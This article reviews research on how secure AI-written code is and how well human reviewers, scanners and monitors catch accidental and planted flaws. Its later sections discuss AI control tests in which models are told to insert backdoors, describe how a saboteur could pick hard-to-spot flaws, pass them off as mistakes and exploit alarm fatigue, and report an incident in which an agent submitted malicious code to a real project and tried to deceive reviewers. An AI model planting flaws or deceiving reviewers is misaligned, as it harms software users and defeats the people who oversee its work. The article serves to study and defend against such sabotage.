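*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares functions that people wrote for more than 17,000 GitHub projects with versions that ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder wrote from the accompanying descriptions. The researchers ran the scanner Semgrep on more than 500,000 samples. On average, the models produced about 5,000 more vulnerable samples than people did in Python and 18,000 more in Java. The AI-written samples more often contained serious flaws such as passwords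 written directly into the code. They were also almost seven lines shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the difference.

In Python, the models produced about 4,000 fewer samples with ordinary defects than people did, but in Java they produced 22,000 more. Veracode also found the worst results in Java, with a pass rate of 30% compared with 63% for Python. It suspects that the models learned from Java code that predates modern security practices, but it hasn't tested this.

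The comparison probably favours the human programmers. Their functions came from existing projects, where review, testing and later fixes may have removed flaws. The AI versions were unedited first drafts, written without the surrounding code. A fairer study would compare first drafts from both, or put both through the same review. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but their experiment measured the person and the tool together.

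The evidence suggests that first drafts from these three models were less secure than code in established projects, especially in Java. It is unclear whether they were less secure than a human programmer's first drafts, and agents now use newer models.

### Do newer models write safer code?

According to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), the share of AI-written code that passes the company's security test has stayed between 45% and slightly over 55% since 2023, while the share free of syntax errors has risen from about 50% to more than 95%. The best model in the summer 2026 test, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous year's best. Model size made almost no difference, but models that reason step by step before answering did slightly better than others (56% compared with 51%).

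This average would rise slowly even if models improved. They already avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography most of the time, so avoiding both every time would raise the average across the four flaws by only 7.5 percentage points. Any larger gain would have to come from cross-site scripting and log injection, where almost every model fails. The test is good evidence that those two problems persist, but weaker evidence that models haven't changed in other ways.

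In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) compared four Claude models on 26 requests that invite a security flaw, checking their Python code with the scanners CodeQL and Bandit. The scanners found no flaws in 54.4% of the first drafts by Claude Opus 4.8, the best result, and in 30.6% of those by the small model Haiku 4.5, the worst. The rate for Sonnet 5 was 34.8%, below the 46.9% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, so a team can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will make its code safer.

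SusVibes scores have improved, from 11.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in Cursor. About half of that rise came from the newer agent completing more tasks. The share of working solutions that were secure rose from 21% to 28%. The surrounding tool matters too. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks in OpenAI's Codex (62.6%) than in Cursor, but 36% of its working solutions in Codex were secure. Newer agents seem to write safer code on these tasks, but most of their working solutions still have a security flaw.

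### Does asking for secure code help?

In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to focus on security tripled the share who found a flaw. Asking models to focus on security when they write code has a less consistent effect.

Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practices and guard against overflows. The share of programs with a flaw fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 250, and memory allocation hardly improved. The models recognised most of their own proven flaws when asked to review the code, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain the flaws. Zhao and colleagues found that even hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem in SusVibes. According to Andročec's summary of *BaxBench*, a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others.

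Andročec's own experiment had a better result. He wrote specifications for 100 web applications and gave each one to two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent built each application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph requiring particular security measures, such as strong password hashing and protection against SQL injection. He then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

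The paragraph reduced the number of findings per application by 35%, with similar results for both agents. Most of the improvement was in basic settings, such as missing security headers (instructions that a website sends to the browser), but high-severity findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit these findings. The experiment also did not include an equally long paragraph about something else for comparison, so the content of the requirements may not be the only cause of the reduction.

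The agents often met the requirements by installing more outside software. The average number of packages an application directly relied on rose from about three to more than six. Serious published warnings about those packages or their dependencies rose from 198 to 344. Some of the added packages served no purpose. Among Node.js applications with no user accounts in their specification, 95% included a package for logins or sessions when the prompt had the security paragraph, compared with 45% when it didn't.

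Most of the new warnings came from three packages, which have safer equivalents. Twelve applications that used only the safer equivalents had no serious warnings, while 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1 each. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but naming the safer packages in the prompt would be easy to try.

Andročec suggests that his result differs from SusVibes because his agents started from scratch, so they received the instruction while choosing the basic settings. In an existing project, someone has already made those choices, and the remaining flaws are in the logic of the new code. That explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same instruction in both situations.

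More specific instructions can have a much larger effect. Surikov cites an experiment in which prompts with guidance on the specific weakness in each task reduced vulnerabilities by 94.5%. To write such a prompt, a team must already know which weakness to warn about, and identifying it is much of a security reviewer's work.

Repeatedly asking a model to improve code can make the code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure programs and asked GPT-4o to revise each one ten times, with no human corrections in between. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, and requests for speed led to 124. Requests for better security led to 38, some of which came from the model replacing standard cryptography with its own. The experiment tested one older model on ten programs, but it is still a reason to review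 the final version of a change even if an earlier version was sound.

### Which flaws would a scanner find?

The figures from Veracode, Surikov, Cotroneo and colleagues, and Andročec come mainly or entirely from scanners, so they mainly count flaws that a scanner can find. A team that runs the same scanner before review could have the agent fix many of these flaws without using a reviewer's time. However, 15% to 22% of attempted repairs in Surikov's experiment introduced a new kind of finding.

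Scanners also raise false alarms. Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 findings as probably false because his test setup was known to cause them. He did not check the rest individually.

A scanner has a clear advantage over a human reviewer at finding flaws in outside packages. The diff may show only one new line with the package's name, and the vulnerable code may be in another package that the first one depends on. A reviewer could read every line of the change and miss the flaw, but a tool that compares the list of packages with published warnings finds it at once.

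The missing overflow check is the opposite case. Blain and Noiseux ran several standard scanners on programs with 90 flaws that the solver had proven. CodeQL found none of them. Semgrep flagged two of the programs, but only because they also called an unsafe function. Together, the tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws (97.8%). This miss rate doesn't apply to vulnerabilities in general, because the company's own tool had found all 90 flaws and many were of the same type. But it does show that scanners can miss a whole class of flaws.

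Human reviewers also did badly on a missing check in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, finding the unchecked number far less often than the SQL injection. Models now avoid SQL injection in most of Veracode's tasks, and scanners can catch much of what remains. The flaws left for a human reviewer are therefore likely to be harder to catch on average than those counted in Veracode's 45%, and may include more missing checks and mistakes that depend on code elsewhere in the project.

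None of these studies measures how common those harder flaws are. Pearce and colleagues excluded flaws that require looking beyond a single file, and the SusVibes scores don't show how many of the insecure solutions a scanner would have flagged. Researchers could find out by running standard scanners on the solutions that work but fail the security tests. The flaws the scanners missed would make a realistic test set for human reviewers.

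## Do people catch the flaws when an AI wrote the code?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested whether people notice flaws in AI-written code that passes its automated checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such flaws (39%). The flaws were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and the participants were checking code they had just asked a coding agent to write. Their task was therefore more like checking an agent's work during development than reviewing a colleague's change.

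### How the experiment worked

The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, such as adding up what each member of a club owes. For each task, they had to get the agent to write a function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. The function had to pass a set of hidden automated checks before they could hand it in. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

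The researchers decided in advance what the agent would get wrong. Each participant received correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code with an obvious defect in two. The obvious defects, such as a function that returned nothing, made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The silent defects passed the checks, so participants could find them only by reading the code closely or trying an example that triggered the defect.

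Participants did two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each kind per round, in an order that varied between participants. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done. One person did nothing on their final task, so there are results for 71 silent defects instead of 72.

### One extra character

In the hardest task, the function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room into one block of time, but keep classes separate if one started just as another ended. The agent's code compared the times with `<=` (less than or equal to) where it needed `<` (less than). A simplified version looks like this:

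```python
def merge_classes(classes):
    merged = []
    for next_start, next_end in sorted(classes):
        if merged and next_start <= merged[-1][1]:  # should be <
            start, current_end = merged[-1]
            merged[-1] = (start, max(current_end, next_end))
        else:
            merged.append((next_start, next_end))
    return merged
```

Most examples give the same answer with either symbol:

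| Classes in one room | Result with `<=` | Result with `<` |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 and 10 to 12 | One block, 9 to 12 | One block, 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 10 and 11 to 12 | Two classes | Two classes |
| 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 | One block, 9 to 11 | Two classes |

Testing one overlapping pair of classes and one pair with a gap between them is reasonable, and both answers come out right. The defect appears only when two classes share an exact boundary. The mistake is similar to the shop wrongly charging shipping on an order of exactly 50.

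Only 1 of the 12 people who received this defect fixed it. The other five defects were easier, some of them much easier:

| Task | What the defect did | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged classes that only touch | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Attendance | Left members out of any second class they attended | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
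| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

These rates are rough because so few people did each task. The true rate for the class times could plausibly be as high as 38%. But the gap between the easiest and hardest defects is too large to be only chance, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. They had not expected the tasks to differ so much.

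### Most people checked, but not for the right thing

Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each case:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
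| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, even a test with a cancelled charge would have given the right answer. To find the flaw, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero.

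Participants recognised the defect in 32 cases (45%) and fixed it in 28 (39%), so the detection rate again depends on which of these counts as a catch.

Participants fixed 18 of 35 defects (51%) in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but when their checks exposed a defect, they recognised it more often, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

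Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. Suspicion probably explains some too, because participants had just seen their results. One said that an unexpected failure made them think there might be a trap. Developers at work rarely find out quickly about every flaw they missed, so the first-round rate of 28% is probably a better guide to how well they check for similar bugs day to day, although they may take more care when the code matters to them.

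Programmers more skilled in Python also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. People who often delegated work to an AI agent were no better at finding its mistakes.

### Confidence was a poor guide

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so a team would learn very little about whether a defect remained by asking developers how confident they were.

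In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar problem with AI-generated assertions, which are lines of code stating something that should be true at that point in a program, such as `assert quantity > 0`. The 86 Python programmers in the experiment judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with similar confidence in both. Adding explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit.

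At those two rates, such a check can achieve little. Suppose that half of 200 assertions are wrong, and that a programmer keeps only the ones they judge to be correct. They would keep 74 correct assertions and 51 incorrect ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 50% to 41%, and 26 correct ones would be lost.

Success was more closely related to time spent on the task than to confidence. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with stopping to read or think.

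The people who caught the defect took longer, but their time includes fixing it, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others. Extra time helps little if a reviewer never thinks of the example that exposes the defect. The class-times task took longer on average than the billing task (8.7 minutes versus 6.1), yet only one person caught its defect, compared with nine for the billing task.

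### A warning may wear off quickly

Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, and Dissanayake and colleagues examined whether this made them more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they completed a task with correct code in between.

If the effect is real, a single success was enough to make people less vigilant. But the evidence is weak because the 11 cases came from just six people, and a few less careful participants among them could have produced much of the difference. The tasks also differed between the groups, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

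The reported totals don't quite match either. The two groups add up to 13 fixes in 35 cases, but the paper gives an overall fix rate of 40% for silent defects after an obvious one, which would be 14 fixes. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

### What happens to security when people code with an assistant?

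None of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* was a security flaw. Several experiments have compared the security of programs that people wrote with and without an AI assistant.

The best-known early result comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a study of 47 students and professionals. Participants with an assistant, which used OpenAI's early coding model Codex, wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

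*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. In that study, 58 students were given a programming task in C, and those with an assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than current ones and suggested code for a person to build on, whereas an agent can write a whole change.

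Mousavi and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 44 professional developers. Each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI tool. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages with that user's permission. The developers knew the researchers would assess the code's function and security.

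With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working version of the harder Gmail program, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in an average of 62 minutes without it. But none of the programs for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

A server proves its identity with a certificate. None of the 44 connection programs checked that the name on the certificate matched the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could intercept the connection. As with the shop's unchecked quantity, the flaw is a missing check, so no line is visibly wrong.

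A program missing even one protection did not count as "fully secure." Every program failed this test, so the overall result can't show whether Copilot made the code more or less secure. The counts of individual flaws suggest that Copilot made little difference. For example, 19 of 22 connection programs written without Copilot used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a safe one, compared with 18 of 22 written with it.

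Few developers recognised the problem. After each task, they rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and in 3 of 44 with it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't confirm Perry and colleagues' finding that assistants increase overconfidence. It also shows that professionals can be overconfident about security without AI.

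Only two developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One asked for a security review of working code and was advised, among other things, to store credentials safely, but ended the task without doing so. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a security instruction tripled detection among reviewers. In this study, all the developers knew that security counted, but that wasn't enough. A reminder can help people use what they already know, but they also need to learn about protections they have never heard of.

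Copilot ran on GPT-4o in this experiment, so newer tools might add some of the missing protections without being asked. The finding that developers often failed to notice the missing protections is more likely to remain true.

### Does an "AI-generated" label make people more careful?

A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code might read it more suspiciously. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. The participants reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, while a device tracked their eyes. Labels attributed some passages to an AI tool called CodeForgeAI and showed the request that had supposedly produced them.

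CodeForgeAI didn't exist, and people had written all the code. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code.

People looked longer at labelled passages, especially complex ones. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages.

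The label didn't change how far participants' eyes jumped between stops. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of careful line-by-line reading and long jumps as a sign of skimming. They conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

That conclusion relies heavily on one measure. A person can read more carefully by spending longer on each line, without making shorter jumps. Khojah and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But 14 participants used the request shown in the label, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing it with the code.

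The researchers put faults into every file, but they did not measure how many participants found, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The experiment therefore shows that an AI label changes how long people look at code, but not whether they catch more flaws.

The interviews suggest that the label can also change what people look for. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all code, while 12 said they changed theirs. Those who trusted AI more expected it to make fewer logical errors, so they concentrated on style and consistency. Those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. A label could therefore draw some reviewers' attention away from logical errors, the kind of mistake a silent defect involves.

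### When passing tests replace reading

Psychologists studied over-reliance on automation, which means accepting a machine's work with less checking than it needs, long before AI wrote code. People monitor an automated system less when it is usually right, and they may accept its output instead of looking for independent evidence. They also get less practice at the task, which makes it harder to step in when the system fails.

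Checking less over time can seem sensible to a reviewer. If an agent's last twenty changes were fine, checking the next one takes time and will probably find nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment, and one described inspecting an AI system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents and found several shortcuts in how they checked the agents' work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Some judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd. When the code used a language or library they didn't know, some trusted the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a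 programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding they "looked legit".

Many developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than the code itself. Another argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were guaranteed to capture everything the software should do.

The argument is sound, but the condition is very hard to meet. A test for the class-times function doesn't check how it handles classes that touch unless the test includes two such classes. If the agent also writes the tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding in them. For example, an agent that treats touching classes as overlapping could write a test that expects them to be merged, and both the code and the test would look fine.

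Security is especially easy to leave out of tests. In the SusVibes benchmark, most solutions that passed the functional tests still had a security flaw.

Some of the developers were more careful. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, and several relaxed their standards mainly for prototypes. The interviews show that some developers take these shortcuts, but they cover only a small group of heavy users in mid-2025, so they can't establish how common the shortcuts are or how many flaws they let through. In a survey for *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 13 of 21 software engineers were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review.

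*Looks Fine to Me* fits this explanation, since participants stayed confident in flawed code that had passed its checks. But the experiment had no comparison group that believed a person had written the code. Reviewers also miss many flaws in human-written code, so over-reliance on AI may account for only some of the misses.

### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would give professional reviewers AI-written and human-written code changes with flaws that are equally hard to find, then compare the detection rates. A search of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment. One may exist elsewhere, but none of the experiments described here can substitute for it. Most of their participants checked code they had requested or helped write. Khojah and colleagues came closest by asking practitioners to review someone else's code, but all of it was human-written,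 and they didn't count how many flaws the reviewers caught.

A good comparison would have to separate any effect of knowing that an AI wrote the code from any effect of the code itself looking different, perhaps neater or more complicated. Researchers could test both by showing reviewers AI-written and human-written code, labeled accurately for some reviewers and falsely for others. They would also need to include changes without flaws, because a label that makes reviewers suspicious could lead them to raise more false alarms as well as catch more flaws.

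Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose that reviewers catch 40% of flaws in human-written code and 30% in AI-written code. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one flaw per reviewer, each group would need about 350 people:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

Researchers could manage with fewer people if each one reviewed several changes, although participants who found one flaw would start to expect more.

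Reviewers might miss more flaws when an AI wrote the code than when a person did, because AI-written code looks polished and passes its tests, or they might catch more because they distrust it and spend longer reading it. The type of flaw probably matters more than either effect, since detection varied widely from flaw to flaw in both the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues and *Looks Fine to Me*. For example, a reviewer who doesn't think to test two classes that touch will miss the defect whoever wrote the code.

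## Does review catch flaws that were planted on purpose?

The experiments described so far mostly tested reviewers on common mistakes that researchers had copied into the code. Reviewers may do worse against a saboteur, who can choose which flaw to plant and where. A saboteur may also need to succeed only once, and can pass off a discovered flaw as a mistake. Nobody knows how often reviewers catch sabotage in real projects, so the evidence comes from a few known cases and from experiments in which people or AI systems deliberately planted flaws.

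### How much does choosing the flaw help?

Detection rates vary so much between flaws that a saboteur could gain a large advantage by choosing which kind to plant. If the rates in *Looks Fine to Me* applied to sabotage, a saboteur who always used the defect that was hardest to detect would face a detection rate of 8%, compared with 39% overall.

But the saboteur has to know which flaw is hardest to catch, and even the researchers who designed those defects had not expected such large differences. The flaw also has to be useful to the saboteur. A function that wrongly merges two classes would annoy a club's members, but it wouldn't help an attacker. And the flaw has to fit the assigned task, because a reviewer would wonder why an agent asked to change a date format had edited the login code. These requirements rule out many flaws that reviewers tend to miss, although no one has measured how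 many. A saboteur who only wants to make the software unreliable has more flaws to choose from.

In *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 17 of 21 participants (81%) did not notice vulnerabilities that a simulated attacker had put into AI-written code. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, which imitated an accidental flaw, 79% of reviewers missed the unchecked number. The two experiments differ too much for a proper comparison, but they give no sign that planted flaws are much harder to notice than accidental ones that are already hard to spot.

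### What happens after a failed attempt?

Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws. A saboteur who plants one flaw has a 20% chance of getting it merged. With ten attempts, if each has the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is much higher:

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

This calculation assumes that the saboteur can keep trying after a failure. If the project bans the saboteur the first time a reviewer catches a planted flaw, the probability of getting any flaw merged stays at 20%.

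Most projects would fall somewhere in between, because reviewers who catch a flaw may think it was a mistake. They would then ask for a correction and go on accepting changes from the same author. If they recognise half of the planted flaws they catch as deliberate, and ban the author only in those cases, a saboteur with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed a third of the time:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

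Repeated attempts at sabotage are therefore worthwhile when they can be passed off as mistakes. Being discovered could have greater consequences for a company's own coding agent than for a person. If the company learned that the model had planted a flaw on purpose, it would have reason to distrust every change the model had written.

### Can reviewers tell sabotage from a mistake?

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the volunteers and professionals who maintain the Linux operating system, without asking for their consent. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) describe three such patches, each changing fewer than five lines. Wu and Lu write that as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw and asked the maintainer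 not to use it.

According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the researchers sent four patches, one of which was valid, and none passed review. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that an advisory board of Linux developers also concluded that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of Linux.

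These accounts agree that no planted flaw got into Linux, but they leave some doubt about whether review was the reason. If a maintainer had already said that a patch looked good, then review had missed the flaw, and the researchers kept it out themselves by warning about it.

Three patches would be too few to estimate a detection rate in any case. Even if the maintainers had missed all three flaws, their true detection rate could plausibly have been as high as 63%, since reviewers who catch 63% of flaws would miss three in a row about 5% of the time.

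Wu and Lu (2021) later withdrew their paper because they had experimented on the Linux community without its consent. Realistic tests like theirs are hard to run because reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, but secretly testing volunteers wastes their time and damages their trust.

The aftermath says more about the difference between sabotage and accident. In April 2021, a leading Linux maintainer banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then had to check 435 changes linked to it, nearly all of them already part of Linux. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

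| Result of the second check | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

At least 64 of the 435 changes (15%) had therefore needed a fix. The university says it submitted all its other work in good faith, including five poor-quality patches from April 2021. If that is true, the original reviewers had let through dozens of ordinary mistakes, which later looked suspicious because of who had sent them.

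During the second check, a maintainer announced that commits from the university's addresses had been submitted in "bad faith". In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Cook (2021), an advisory board member speaking for himself, replied that the announcement should have distinguished more clearly between intentional and unintentional flaws.

When a project rejects a bad change, it needs to know whether the author planted the flaw. Fixing that one change may be enough if it was an honest mistake, but after sabotage someone should check everything else the author has contributed, which in the Linux case meant hundreds of changes.

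### A planted flaw also has to work

Saboteurs may not have the advantage, because a planted flaw, unlike an accidental one, has to work when the saboteur needs it. Until then, it has to survive automated tests, later edits to the same code, and use by people who may notice something odd.

The best-known example is the backdoor in xz, a data-compression package used in many versions of Linux. Software engineer Andres Freund discovered it in March 2024, though he wasn't looking for sabotage. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processing power and unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. In his test, the computer took 0.8 seconds to refuse a login, up from 0.3 seconds. He traced the delay to xz and at first suspected that someone had tampered with only one Linux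 distribution's copy.

Review did not stop the backdoor from being released. Freund concluded that the person who added it to the project was probably involved, although someone could instead have taken over that person's computer. Code review does little to stop sabotage by someone the project trusts to protect its code.

The backdoor was caught because it slowed down logins and caused errors and crashes on some systems. Its author had to publish another version to try to fix the errors and crashes. When Freund reported the backdoor, the affected versions were mostly in pre-release editions of Linux distributions.

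This supports the idea that side effects can expose planted flaws, but the discovery also involved luck. If the delay had been too short to notice, the backdoor might have spread much further. Known cases may also make saboteurs look clumsier than they are, because a backdoor without side effects is less likely to be found.

In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) argue that only luck and manual review have stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source software. They built a tool, Lily, that makes discovery depend less on luck. Lily runs the new version of a program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. It raises an alarm if an input causes an unusual combination of requests that the same input did not cause in the old version.

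The researchers tested Lily on 13 changes with backdoors and 432 sound ones. On average, it detected 90% of the backdoors and raised a false alarm on 0.2% of the sound changes. On complete software releases, which combine many changes, it detected 83%, with a false alarm rate of 4.3%. The researchers think Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, which do not include xz.

Thirteen backdoors are a small sample, and some were artificial. Lily also depends on the backdoor making the program do something unusual. It probably wouldn't detect the shop's missing quantity check, because the program would handle an order for minus three lamps much like any other order. Later testing therefore protects better against backdoors that add hidden behaviour than against missing checks.

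### One sabotaged change in 10,000

Sabotage is probably rare, which creates a problem even for a good reviewer. Suppose that one change in 10,000 contains sabotage, and that a reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Out of 10,000 changes, the reviewer can expect to catch 0.8 sabotaged changes and to flag about 200 sound ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.02 \times 9{,}999} \approx \frac{0.8}{200.8} \approx 0.4\%$$

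Reviewers would have to investigate about 250 alarms to find one case of sabotage. If each takes an hour, that is 250 hours of work, although some false alarms may reveal ordinary bugs worth fixing.

The result depends heavily on how common sabotage is and how often the reviewer raises false alarms. The detection rate is 80% in every row of this table:

| Share sabotaged | False alarm rate | Sound changes flagged per 10,000 | Expected catches | Alarms that are right |
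|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 198 | 80 | 29% |

Raising the detection rate makes much less difference. If sabotage occurred once in 10,000 changes and the false alarm rate stayed at 2%, even a reviewer who caught all sabotage would be right in only 0.5% of alarms. The one in 10,000 rate is an illustration, since no one knows the real rate.

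Someone also has to check each alarm carefully. A person who has investigated 200 false alarms may expect the next one to be false and give it only a quick look. If they wrongly dismiss half of the true alarms, the detection rate of the whole process falls from 80% to 40%.

Alarms that are almost always wrong can still be useful. A random sample of 200 of the 10,000 changes would have a 2% chance of including the sabotaged one. The 200 or so that the reviewer flags have an 80% chance, so checking them is about 40 times as likely to find the sabotage.

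### What can tests show when a model is told to sabotage?

Control experiments measure how much sabotage would get through if a capable AI model tried to plant flaws. Researchers tell a model to insert a backdoor while it completes a programming task. A trusted monitor then scores how suspicious the code looks, and people use the scores to choose a limited share to audit. The researchers measure how many backdoors this process catches and how much useful work it lets the model do.

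These experiments generally found that a monitor makes a small number of human audits much more effective, but that some backdoors still get through. In a related test with AI reviewers and no human auditors, *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that single reviewers caught 85% to 91% of the working flaws that AI attackers had planted as instructed.

Tests that instruct a model to sabotage code estimate how often review catches sabotage, but they can't show how often a model would attempt it without being told to. A team needs both rates to estimate its risk. If review catches 80% of sabotaged changes and a model sabotages one change in 10,000, an average of 20 sabotaged changes per million would escape. If the model sabotages one change in a million, the average would be 0.2.

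The tests are still useful because they show whether a team's safety depends on the model's good behaviour. If reviewers catch nearly every flaw a model plants when it is trying its best, the team has some protection even if it has misjudged the model's intentions.

This reasoning works only if the model does its best to plant flaws that reviewers will miss. Some models refuse to plant flaws, and others might hold back, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. A model with its own reasons for sabotage might also choose different flaws from one following a researcher's instructions.

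### An agent that tried to deceive reviewers without being told to

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a July 2026 test of how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. During the test, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive people into approving it, although the testers had not told it to deceive anyone. A maintainer of the project refused to accept the code.

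A university student who was not part of the project had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. The agent disputed this, and the student began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

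Human judgment therefore stopped the attack, but it took more than a single person reading a diff. Someone had to volunteer to look and then run the code instead of accepting the author's explanation. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

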